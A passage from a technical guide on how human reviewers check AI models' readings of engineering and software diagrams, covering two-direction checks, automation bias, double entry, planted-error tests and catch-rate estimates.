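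### Repeated readings and a second model

Running the same model several times can reveal errors that break no rule. A connection that appears in only some of the runs deserves a closer look. The software should show the reviewer every item that appeared in any run, along with the number of runs that included it. If it keeps only the majority's version, it may discard a faint line that only one run detected.

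Comparing readings from repeated runs works best for errors that vary between runs. Suppose a model misreads a certain connection in 30% of runs, always in the same way, and the runs are independent. Three readings will disagree 63% of the time and all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. If a confusing crossing misleads the model in 95% of runs, all three readings will be wrong 86% of the time, and their agreement will make the error look correct.

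A different model may not have the same weakness. It should read the drawing without seeing the first reading, because the tendency described in *Words or Vision* could lead it to accept a reading it is asked to check. Crowded drawings may make this worse. In tests for *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave a wrong number of objects in an image, and models stopped correcting the error as the number of objects grew.

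Comparing two independent readings takes some care because the models may use different names for the same box. Printed tags make matching easy, and positions help where there are no tags. Zhang and colleagues matched components by the similarity of their descriptions, which works for "user database" and "customer database" but could also merge two separate boxes.

Different models can still make the same error. They may all misread the same blurred corner, and they have many of the same tendencies because their training material is similar. The tests with blank circuit images suggest that models would also agree on some details that an unusual diagram doesn't contain. When models agree on part of a reading, reviewers have a reason to check other parts first, but the agreement doesn't show that the part is right.

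### Parsing the source file instead

If the source file for a drawing still exists, a program can extract the components and connections directly, without the risk of misreading lines. For plant diagrams, the Python library pyDEXPI turns DEXPI files into tables, JSON or graphs. For software diagrams, Threat Thinker accepts Mermaid code and files from the drawing tools draw.io and Threat Dragon, as well as screenshots. It's worth asking the drawing's owner for the source file before building a pipeline that reads pictures.

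*GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* illustrates the benefit with a test in which researchers asked models 19 questions about one plant drawing, supplied as an image, as the DEXPI file or as a graph made from that file. The simplest graph left out much of the detail about individual pipe fittings and instruments.

| What the model received | GPT-5's score | GPT-4o mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.76 | 0.55 |
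| DEXPI file | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Complete graph | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Simplified graph | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The simplified graph also cut GPT-5's cost per question from about 17.5 cents with the DEXPI file to 2.7 cents. But on questions about a single value, GPT-5 scored lower with the simplified graph (0.91) than with the complete one (0.95). The evidence is thin because it comes from one drawing and another model scored the answers. The scores also average correctness with qualities such as relevance, so a wrong answer on the right topic could still earn points.

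A parsed file can have its own faults. In draw.io, an arrow can look connected to a box without being attached to it. The file then contains only the arrow's coordinates, and a simple parser will miss the connection. A trust boundary may be only a dashed rectangle, so the program has to work out from positions which components are inside it. The file may also be older than the printed sheet or lack handwritten changes. A reviewer still needs to compare the parsed file briefly with the current drawing, but can concentrate on unattached arrows, boundaries and handwritten changes.

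Companies that have source files for only some of their drawings can use those files to test a model before it reads the rest. They can export the files as images, have the model read the images, and compare its readings with the parsed files. Exported images are cleaner than old scans, so the model will probably make more errors on the drawings that exist only on paper.

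## Checking a reading against the drawing, step by step

After the automatic checks, a reviewer can compare a reading with its drawing in eight steps. Most come from how engineers check each other's drawings by hand.

1. Confirm that the reading and the drawing have the same sheet number and revision, and find the legend.
2. Count the components on the drawing, and the lines at each one, before opening the reading.
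3. Go through the drawing item by item and look for each item in the reading, to find omissions.
4. Go through the reading entry by entry and look for each entry on the drawing, to find inventions.
5. Trace each connection from end to end and check its direction.
6. Check which components each boundary encloses, then check the values.
7. Ask someone who knows the system about every item that the model inferred.
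8. Correct the reading, approve it, and run the later steps again from the approved version.

Suppose the model reads the drawing of the web service from earlier and lists all six components but only four connections: browser → gateway, gateway → application server, application server → database, and administrator's laptop → database. The last one is wrong, because the laptop's line on the drawing ends at the application server. The model has also left out the arrow from the database to the external backup store.

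### Before opening the reading

Piping Designers' *Checking Drawings* (2014), a page of advice for people who draw pipework, begins with the title block, the panel that identifies a drawing. The revision there should match the one recorded in the reading. The reviewer also needs that revision's legend, which might show that a dashed arrow means a connection planned for next year.

The date on the sheet also helps a reviewer judge how likely the drawing is to match the current system. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025) suggests comparing a document's date with known maintenance periods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partners including the US agency CISA wrote this guidance on documenting the computer systems that control physical equipment.

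The reviewer counts the components in the drawing before looking at the model's reading, because seeing the model's number first can influence the count. A reviewer who expects 73 components and counts 72 will probably assume they skipped one.

Counting the lines that arrive at each component separately from those that leave it finds more errors than a single total. In the example, the drawing has two lines arriving at the application server, but the reading has only one. At the database, the drawing has one line arriving and one leaving, while the reading has two arriving. A reviewer who counted only the lines touching the database would get two for both the drawing and the reading, because the false connection offsets the missing one. On plant drawings, a team first has to agree how to count a branching pipe, since a pipe joining three vessels could count as two connections or three.

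### Two passes in opposite directions

When checking from the drawing to the reading, the reviewer can highlight each symbol and line on a copy of the sheet after finding its entry in the reading. Piping designers do something similar when they check an isometric, a drawing of a single pipe run, against the plant's flowsheet. The State of Tennessee's *Quality Manual* (2025), written for transport projects, uses yellow for correct items and red for corrections, and treats a check as complete only when everything on the sheet is highlighted in yellow. Florida's Department of Transportation (FDOT, 2022) tells reviewers not to highlight anything they haven't checked, so that skipped items don't look approved.

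For the pass from reading to drawing, the reviewer ticks each entry in the text after finding it on the sheet. Together, the two passes give this result for the example:

| Connection | On the drawing? | In the reading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser → gateway | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Gateway → application server | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Application server → database | Yes | Yes | Correct |
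| Laptop → application server | Yes | No | Omission |
| Database → backup store | Yes | No | Omission |
| Laptop → database | No | Yes | Invention |

A reviewer who goes only from the drawing to the reading will find two arrows without entries and add them, which leaves six connections, one of them false. A reviewer who goes only from the reading to the drawing will find the false connection and will probably notice where the laptop's line really ends. But none of the four entries mentions the backup store, so nothing directs the reviewer to its arrow.

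Auditors check a company's stock in both directions for the same reason. The standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* gives the example of tracing some items from the records to the physical stock and others from the stock to the records. According to aCOWtancy, a study site for accountancy students, starting from the stock tests whether the records are complete, while starting from the records tests whether the listed goods exist.

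Automatic checks can flag both errors in the example but can't confirm them. They would flag the backup store as isolated, and laptop → database for breaking the rule that every data flow must start or end at a process. But the real arrow from the database to the backup store also breaks that rule, so the reviewer still has to look at the drawing before deleting anything.

### Lines, boundaries and values

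To check a connection, the reviewer should follow the line from its source with a pen or cursor and look at the reading only after reaching the other end. Finding both ends on the sheet doesn't show that a line joins them, and a reviewer who already knows where the line is supposed to go may choose whichever branch leads there at a crossing. If the line runs off the sheet, the reviewer has to open the next sheet. The piping advice likewise includes checking flow direction and every continuation.

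A reviewer can check a boundary by following its outline all the way round, writing down what is inside, and then listing the arrows that cross it. Three arrows cross the trust boundary in the web service's drawing, but only two do in the reading, which omits the backup connection. Counting the crossings would not reveal the laptop's false connection, because it crosses the boundary just as the real one does.

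For values, the reviewer should check both the digits and the object that each value describes.

### Inferred items and corrections

The NCSC guidance recommends that experts on a system check whether its documents match their understanding of it. It adds that staff often know about changes that nobody recorded. A reviewer will learn more by asking an open question, such as "How do administrators reach the service?", than by asking whether the model's guess is right, because a busy colleague may just agree.

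If the expert confirms an inferred item, the reading should name the expert and note that the item isn't on the drawing. If nobody can confirm it, the item should stay labeled "inferred" or be removed from the reading, depending on what the later steps need.

Corrections can introduce new errors, so Tennessee's procedure gives the work to at least two people. The checker must not have prepared the drawing. The designer reviews the checker's corrections, discusses any disagreement with the checker and then makes the changes. The checker then compares the marked copy with a clean new one. A model's reading has no human designer to object to a mistaken correction, so on important drawings a second engineer should review the corrections. The automatic checks are also worth rerunning, since they take seconds and can catch a mistyped name.

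### Scoring the example

By the measures that Zhu and colleagues use for plant drawings, the reading scores as follows:

- Component accuracy: 6 / 6 = 100%
- Connection accuracy: 3 / 5 = 60%
- Total accuracy: (6 + 3) / (6 + 5) = 9 / 11, or about 82%
- Structural distance, which counts missing, extra and mistyped items: 2 missing + 1 extra = 3

The six components are the easier part to read, and they raise total accuracy. Total accuracy also doesn't reflect items the model invented, because it counts only how many of the drawing's items the model got right. Ten more false connections would leave it at 82% but raise the structural distance to 13. None of the four measures covers the trust boundary, so every score would be the same if the model had put the backup store inside it.

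Under the common version of STRIDE, each data flow gets three checks, so the five real connections should produce 15. The faulty reading produces 12, but three of those are for laptop → database, which is not one of the five. Together, the two errors leave the threat model without six of the 15 checks it should have.

Because of the laptop error, the analysis will cover traffic between the laptop and the database, and perhaps recommend stricter database logins, but it will omit the administrators' actual route into the application server. The laptop is still in the threat model as an entry point, though, and an administrator who reads the list may well object that nobody logs in to the database directly.

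The missing backup connection gives a reviewer less to object to. The reading still includes the backup store, and *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* notes that STRIDE associates data stores with information disclosure, so the threat list may include a thief who reads the stored files. But without the arrow, the reading doesn't show that these files are copies of the database or that they leave the trusted area. The list will therefore contain no threat to the transfer, and the later steps are unlikely to produce a recommendation to encrypt the data before it leaves.

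For a company mainly worried about stolen customer data, the missing backup connection is the more serious error. Total accuracy weights the two errors equally, since each reduces the number of correct connections by one. Structural distance ranks them in the wrong order, with two points for the laptop and one for the backup store. The share of boundary-crossing connections that the model got right, one in three, is more useful for this purpose.

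### What to check first when time is short

A reviewer without time for the whole procedure should start with the items where a misreading would do the most harm. For a threat model, these are the connections that cross a trust boundary. For control code, they are the signal lines between sensors, controllers and valves, along with safety devices such as relief valves.

After those, connections generally deserve attention before components, because models misread connections more often. Among the remaining items, long lines, crossings and anything unusual for that type of system come first, and labels that no later step uses can be left until later.

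If a reviewer has time for only one full pass, it should go from the drawing to the reading, because omissions are the errors a later review is least likely to catch.

Software can also select the items to check. In *Reducing human effort in engineering drawing validation*, Rica, Moreno-García and colleagues (2020) studied software that converts printed oil and gas drawings into editable files. They highlighted the components that the software might have misidentified, and the engineer checked only those. They report that this cut human effort by about 40% while keeping the process free of errors. The study predates today's multimodal models, and the method depends on knowing which items are doubtful. It also can't show what the software missed, because only existing entries can be highlighted.

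### Two documented procedures

Two recent papers describe people checking structured material that a language model extracted. The model worked entirely from text in one paper and mainly from text in the other, so neither paper tests the reading of lines on a drawing.

*From Text to Structure* (Lipizzi, 2025) proposes a method developed at the Stevens Institute of Technology. A model turns documents about a system into statements of the form subject, relationship, object, such as "supply chain, includes, sourcing". Software turns these statements into a graph, which an expert edits and validates. Lipizzi chose a graph because a long list of statements is hard for a person to validate.

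In the trial, GPT-4 extracted 360 statements from a 42-page chapter on supply chains, without its pictures. The resulting graph had 446 components and 360 connections. No expert reviewed or edited the graph, so the trial gives no evidence about expert review, the step that matters most here. An expert would probably have had work to do. Each connection can reduce the number of separate pieces by at most one, so the graph must have at least 86 pieces. Some of these may really be separate, but others could be disconnected because the model used two names for the same thing.

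Lipizzi also tested the graph with 55 sentences, some sensible and some absurd, by measuring how close each was in meaning to the extracted statements. "Suppliers provide materials" matched well, and "supply chain plays football" didn't match at all. A test like this can reject nonsense, but it would be a weak check for diagrams, where a wrong reading such as "the laptop connects to the database" is as sensible as the correct one.

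In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash fill in a JSON template with data from each of 39 published evaluations of software architectures. Two of the researchers then compared every JSON file with its source paper.

To check factuality, they looked in the paper for support for every claim in the file and removed anything the model had inferred. To check completeness, they looked through the paper's text and diagrams for information missing from the file. They also looked for information that was correct but in the wrong part of the template, an error similar to putting a component on the wrong side of a boundary.

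All 39 files followed the template's format exactly, so format validation would have passed them all, but seven (18%) lacked scenarios that were in the papers. In two more (5%, though the paper reports about 6%), the model made up minor details where the source was ambiguous, instead of writing "Unknown" as prompted. These counts include only the errors that the two researchers noticed.

### The approval record

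An approved reading needs a record that lets a later user see exactly what the approval covers. For the web service, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drawing | Web service data flow diagram, revision C |
| Reading | Version 1 from the model, version 2 after correction |
| Model and prompt | Name and version of each |
| Checked | All components and connections, trust boundary |
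| Not checked | Notes in the margin |
| Changes | Deleted laptop → database; added laptop → application server and database → backup store |
| Open question | Does a backup service sit between the two stores? |
| Reviewer and approver | Names and dates |

Florida's transportation department uses a stamp with a line for each stage of a check, from the original document to the verified changes. Whoever completes a stage initials and dates its line. Without separate lines, it is often unclear whether a signature means that someone found the errors or confirmed the corrections.

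The team should keep both the model's original reading and the corrected one. Comparing the two over many drawings shows which errors the model tends to make, and so where reviewers should look first. The NCSC guidance also recommends version control, so that people can trace each change to a system's documentation. It warns that such documentation is valuable to attackers. This applies to an approved reading too, because it lists a system's parts and the routes between them.

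### What to recheck after a change

When a designer changes a drawing that someone has already checked, the State of Tennessee requires a new check of the changed parts only. The same rule works for a reading if someone edits the approved reading by hand to match the revised drawing.

If the model reads the new revision from scratch, nobody has checked any of the new reading, even where the drawing stayed the same. Software can list the differences between the new reading and the approved one, which greatly reduces the work on the unchanged parts. The changed parts need a fresh comparison that starts from the drawing. For example, if revision D adds a monitoring service and the model misses it, the old and new readings will match and the software will report no difference.

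Approved readings remain valid after a change of model or prompt, because people checked them against the drawings. New readings may contain different errors, though, so before relying on the new version, the team can run it on drawings that already have approved readings and see whether its errors are different. A new prompt may also require details that the old one didn't, such as whether each connection uses encryption, and nobody will have checked those details in the older readings.

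If only a later step changes, the team can keep the reading but needs to produce and review the outputs again. If the changed step uses details that reviewers had skipped, they need to check those details against the drawing. For example, reviewers may have skipped pipe diameters because they were irrelevant to a threat model, but a program that calculates flow rates needs them.

### When the drawing itself is wrong

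On 2 April 2019, flammable isobutylene leaked from a fractured section of piping at the KMCO chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, and exploded. According to the CSB (2023), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, the explosion killed one worker, seriously injured two and injured at least 28 others.

*Are Your P&IDs Up to Date?* (2024), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a plant drawing that left out a strainer that later failed, along with a nearby check valve and manual isolation valves. Together, these parts created a section of pipe where liquid could be trapped and produce enormous pressure as it expanded. The company used this version of the drawing for a hazard analysis and a later revalidation. Neither team noticed the omissions, so both missed the hazard.

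A perfect reading of this drawing would have left out the same parts. A reviewer could have compared every symbol and line in both directions and found a structural distance of zero. The reviewer's best chance of finding the fault would have been the conversation with someone who knew the plant, and even then the right question would have had to come up.

Finding such faults requires evidence from outside the drawing. The AIChE bulletin recommends that teams analysing hazards visit the part of the plant they are studying. For control networks, NCSC suggests software that monitors traffic without interfering with it and can reveal connections missing from the documents.

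A reviewer who learns that a valve is missing from the drawing should report it to the drawing's owner and ask for a new revision. Adding the valve to the reading without comment would leave everyone else working from the faulty drawing. The next reviewer would also find no valve on the drawing and delete the entry as an invention. If the later steps can't wait for the new revision, the entry should state that the drawing omits the valve and name the person who saw it in the plant.

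## How many errors reviewers catch

Published catch rates (the share of errors that a reviewer notices) are hard to find for models' readings of diagrams. Studies of similar tasks, such as checking copied data or facts that a model took from documents, suggest that people who only compare the source and the copy by eye miss many errors, especially omissions. Repeating part of the work without seeing the first answer is the best-supported remedy.

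### Studies of people checking charts and diagrams

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports a test of a similar task, in which people checked values that a multimodal model had read from charts. The software drew the extracted points over the original chart. For bar charts, participants verified 15 points in 31.73 seconds on average, or about two seconds per point. They found the overlay clear and helpful, but rated their trust in the model's uncorrected output lower. These results don't show how many errors participants caught, since a careless reviewer can also be fast and satisfied. Checking a bar is also easier than checking a connection in a diagram, because the reviewer has to look in only one place.

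In *DIAGRAMS* (2026), reviewers corrected a model's choice of the diagram regions that support the answer to a question. They added 16,964 regions that the model had not proposed. About 80% of these already had boxes around them, so the reviewers only had to select them. Reviewers can evidently repair omissions when the software outlines the candidates, but the total excludes any omissions they overlooked.

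Reviewers also disagreed more on circuit diagrams than on charts. On two criteria, Cohen's kappa was 0.46 and 0.54 for 100 circuit items, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for 100 chart items. When two reviewers disagree about what a circuit diagram supports, at least one is probably missing errors or reporting false ones.

Reviewers who are unfamiliar with a notation can report errors that don't exist. For *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models* (2026), people reviewed generated diagrams in SysML, a notation for engineered systems. They were less certain about notation and completeness than about the subject matter. Some disagreed about the direction of one relation, then confirmed that the diagram had followed the dataset's documented convention. Someone reviewing a model's reading of a diagram could similarly "correct" an arrow that the model had read correctly.

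### Looking again or entering again

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the task, in which someone copies data from paper into a computer and then checks the copy. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) had 195 undergraduates each enter 30 data sheets using one of three randomly assigned methods. One group entered the data once, another entered it once and then checked it by eye, and the third entered it twice (double entry).

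Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than no check at all. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistent a questionnaire is, and some of those values were off by more than 0.40.

In double entry, by contrast, the computer compares the two versions and reports where they differ, as *Check it* (2011) explains. The person has to read the source correctly at least once but doesn't have to notice the error.

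Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, ran a test closer to the review of a model's reading, because participants looked for errors that someone else had made. The researchers planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than visual checking, reading aloud with a partner and reading aloud alone, but it was slower.

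Double entry still left some errors. In each case, the user had made the two entries match, sometimes by changing a correct value. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person who checks them against the original sheet.

Neither experiment gives a figure that a plant or security team could use as its own catch rate. The participants were students with no stake in the data, whereas an engineer who knows what a relief valve does has more reason to be careful. On the other hand, a data sheet has a fixed place for every value, so a missing number should be easier to notice than a missing connection on a diagram.

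### Checking what a model took from documents

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews extract the same details from dozens of published studies, and they now often have a language model do the first pass. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual human-only process with extraction by a model whose output a person verified. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six real reviews. The model was one of three versions of Claude, the newest being 3.5 Sonnet.

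| | Model, then human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the correct items found) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of the recorded items that were correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The model with a human check did slightly better than people alone and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. After the check, about one in ten items that belonged in the data was still missing, while fewer than one in a hundred of the recorded items were wrong. Missed items were the most common error both with the model and when people worked alone.

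These results describe the finished data. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number of errors in the model's draft before anyone checked it.

Newer models seem to leave reviewers the same kind of work. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and found that most faulty answers were partly correct but lacked a minor detail, such as the range of a measurement. According to the paper, human verification should fill these gaps easily. The results from Gartlehner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since omissions were the errors their reviewers most often left uncorrected.

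Checking a draft also worked better than starting from nothing in a smaller pilot. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports that two researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with a model's output as a reference. With the output, their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and their average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a larger time saving of at least 40% in simulated work on clinical trial plans.

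Human verification still takes most of the time when a model extracts the data. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with the model and human verification, and about 240 minutes by hand. Using the model with verification therefore took an hour longer than using the model alone, but nearly three hours less than manual extraction.

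### Why reviewers accept wrong entries

A suggested answer can change how an expert reads an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

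| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a strong case of automation bias. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be weaker in diagram checks if reviewers follow each line to see where it ends, because that settles the question, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement.

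Physicians have shown the same bias with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a state-of-the-art model even when it was wrong. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, a classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that the physicians with help weren't copying its assessments. This result doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

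People can also reject good output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

The effort of checking a diagram reading could make automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify. On a crowded plant drawing, long lines with many crossings take the most effort to trace and are also among the lines that models misread most. A tired or rushed reviewer will be most tempted to trust the model's reading on those lines.

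Fluent text may lead reviewers to miss more errors. A sentence such as "administrators manage the database from a dedicated laptop" sounds as if its writer knows it is true. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident wording increases automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have generally found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas a model that reads 99% of elements correctly gives the reviewer about one wrong entry in a hundred, so the reviewer has longer to form a habit of approving. As models improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. If a better model cut the errors in a set of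 drawings from ten to two, and the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the number left after review would still drop from two to one, but the review would remove one error instead of eight.

Omissions are hard for reviewers to notice even when they are common, and models used as checkers also have trouble noticing them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, calls this weakness in models "omission blindness".

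### Reading part of the drawing first

To avoid automation bias, a reviewer can read part of the drawing before seeing the model's version. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a project that put the human reading first for this reason. People extracted all the data from scientific papers, GPT-4 then looked for disagreements, and a person settled each one. The project did not test whether this order helped.

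The stronger evidence comes from the experiments on double entry, because the second copy is also made from the source. For the web service, a reviewer could list every arrow that crosses the trust boundary without seeing the model's reading, and software would then list the differences. If the reviewer found three crossings and the reading had only two, the software would flag the missing backup connection, so the reviewer wouldn't have to notice the omission.

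This takes longer than glancing at the reading. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, fully annotating a software diagram by hand took a little over an hour, so a quarter of one might take 15 minutes. It also covers only the part the reviewer has read. Whoever settles the differences has to go back to the drawing, or they may repeat the mistake of the students who made two entries match.

### Judging from evidence

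Reviewers can also rely too much on a proposed answer when the evidence is harder to consult. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examines the instruction files that developers write for AI coding agents. A language model turned written rules, such as "the client must not import server code", into a structured form that a program could test. Models also proposed labels for the results, with a file and line number as evidence. To keep human reviewers from relying on the proposed labels, the researchers told them to judge from the code instead.

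The second reviewer accepted 122 of 126 labels on three of the checks, but had seen the first reviewer's labels. Ghimire and Damian acknowledge that independent reviewers might have agreed less. They didn't test whether the instruction to use the evidence made a difference.

The second reviewer of the structured rules accepted 34 of 40, and five of the six disagreements arose because the review sheet left out two fields. Similarly, reviewers can't meaningfully approve the direction of a connection if the reading stores it but the review screen doesn't show it.

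*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving people a visual or written reason for a machine's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A pointer to a place on the drawing is more useful than a reason because the reviewer can look there, but it helps only if they do.

### A model as the second checker

Having another model do the checking may save time, but that model can miss many errors. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested this by planting errors in data that people had extracted from ten documents. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, which together put wrong data in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells. It caught one of four passages of random text.

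Current models would probably do better, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of more than 350 models that found their errors to be strongly correlated, even between models from different companies.

People and models seem to make different errors. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared them at extracting data from ultrasound reports and found that they failed on different types of field. The model was 97.3% accurate on dates but only 77.3% on fields that required choosing a category. This is encouraging for human review, although a reviewer who has just read the model's answer is no longer fully independent of it.

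### Making the reviewer decide

Review software has to treat an untouched entry as either approved or unapproved. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, every component and connection that the software extracted from a figure started as included, and reviewers had to exclude the unsupported ones. The researchers argue that this avoids confirmation bias, but they don't present a test of that claim. The design seems at least as likely to encourage the bias, because a reviewer who does nothing approves everything. Experts reviewing Auspex's threat categories could also accept a label by doing nothing, so the near-absence of corrections could mean either that they agreed with the labels or that they didn't check them.

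The alternative is to leave each entry unapproved until the reviewer chooses "on the drawing", "not on the drawing" or "unclear". This at least records which entries someone has dealt with, but a bored reviewer can click "on the drawing" 91 times in a few minutes without checking the drawing. It also doesn't prompt reviewers to look for connections the model missed, because those have no entry.

A better prompt asks reviewers what they see in the diagram. The software could ask where the line from the laptop ends and show the model's answer only after the reviewer responds. It could also ask how many lines leave the database, which would expose the missing backup arrow. The case for such questions rests on an analogy with double entry, so the questions themselves need testing. They take longer to answer than a yes-or-no prompt, so a team might use them only for the most important connections.

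### Adding a second reviewer

In theory, a second person greatly reduces errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites a calculation for medicines in which an independent double check cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). The calculation assumes that the second person fails 5% of the time and is no more likely to fail when the first person has.

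Reviewers can miss many of the errors in the data they check. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract data on side effects from medical trials and then cross-check it. Cross-checking reduced the error rate per study by only about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other trials. The participants were postgraduate students, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), so experienced reviewers might do better.

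Two reviewers cost about twice as much as one, and the second catches few additional errors if they can see the first reviewer's marks. A team that pays for two should have them work separately until both have finished.

### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in readings it has already corrected and counting how many the reviewers find. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) proposes such a test for people who check database queries written by a model, because its data could not show whether users notice a query that runs but gives the wrong result.

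The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, which the team can find by comparing the model's original readings with the approved versions. They should include deleted connections, reversed arrows and lines that end at the wrong component. It helps to report omissions and inventions separately. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted inventions but only 10 of 20 planted omissions, the overall catch rate of 70% doesn't show that they missed half the omissions.

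A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If they find 96 of 120, the rate is the same and the interval narrows to about 72% to 86%.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same model scored 0.939 on false statements researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians selected. The size of the gap may be different for human reviewers, but they would probably also do better on planted errors, since these are limited to mistakes someone thought of. Planting errors also makes them more common, and reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual. These effects would all make the measured catch rate too high.

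A team needs a written definition of an error before it starts counting. When one study of clinical notes changed its standard, the share of notes with something to report rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The team also needs to choose the sheets at random. Ghimire and Damian found that the structured form was wrong for 15 of the 51 rules (29%) that their program had flagged as broken, but for only 2 of the 80 unflagged rules they checked. Checking only the flagged rules would have overstated the error rate.

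The software must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all after the test, so that none reaches a threat model or control program.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two independent reviewers can estimate the number of real errors without planting any. Suppose that the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. The second reviewer's errors serve as a sample on which to test the first. If the first found m of those n₂ errors, their catch rate is about m / n₂, and the total number of errors is about:

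N = n₁ ÷ (m / n₂) = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are shared, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one remains. The estimated catch rates are 8 / 10 = 80% for the first reviewer, 8 / 12 = 67% for the second, and 14 / 15 = 93% for the pair.

The formula assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one found than an error the first one missed. Errors that are hard for both reviewers to spot break this assumption. Suppose the drawings have five more errors, all at confusing crossings, and both reviewers miss them. The counts are still 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 20. Six errors remain instead of one, and the pair's catch rate is 70%.

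When reviewers share blind spots, the estimate of total errors is too low, and the review seems to catch a larger share of them than it does. Letting one reviewer see the other's marks has a similar effect, because it increases the overlap. If the reviewers specialise, for example with one concentrating on labels and the other on connections, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

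Only confirmed errors should count, since a false correction by one reviewer would also inflate the total. The estimate is sensitive to small changes, rising from 15 to about 17 if there are 7 shared errors instead of 8, so it is best to combine the results from many sheets. The total should be treated as a likely minimum, because reviewers of the same drawings usually find the same things difficult.

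### What a catch rate leaves on a sheet

A catch rate that seems good can still leave errors on many sheets. The next table shows this for a sheet with three errors, the average for 300 elements read at 99% accuracy, assuming each error is equally likely to be caught.

| | One reviewer, 50% | Two independent reviewers, 50% each | One reviewer, 80% | Two independent reviewers, 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
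| Combined catch rate | 50% | 75% | 80% | 96% |
| Average errors left | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Chance of finding all three | 12.5% | 42% | 51% | 88% |

A single reviewer who catches 80% of errors still leaves at least one on about half of such sheets. If the reviewer catches 50%, seven in eight sheets still contain an error after approval. The figures in the columns for two reviewers are too optimistic, for the same reason that the two-reviewer estimate tends to be too low.

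Review also changes the mix of errors. Suppose two of the three errors are inventions and one is an omission, and reviewers catch 90% of inventions and 50% of omissions, as in the planted test. On average, 0.2 inventions and 0.5 omissions remain, so omissions rise from a third of the errors to about 70%.

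## Deciding which readings need a person

A reading is worth reviewing when the errors a reviewer is likely to catch would cost more than the review. For a single reading, the condition is:

p × d × L > c

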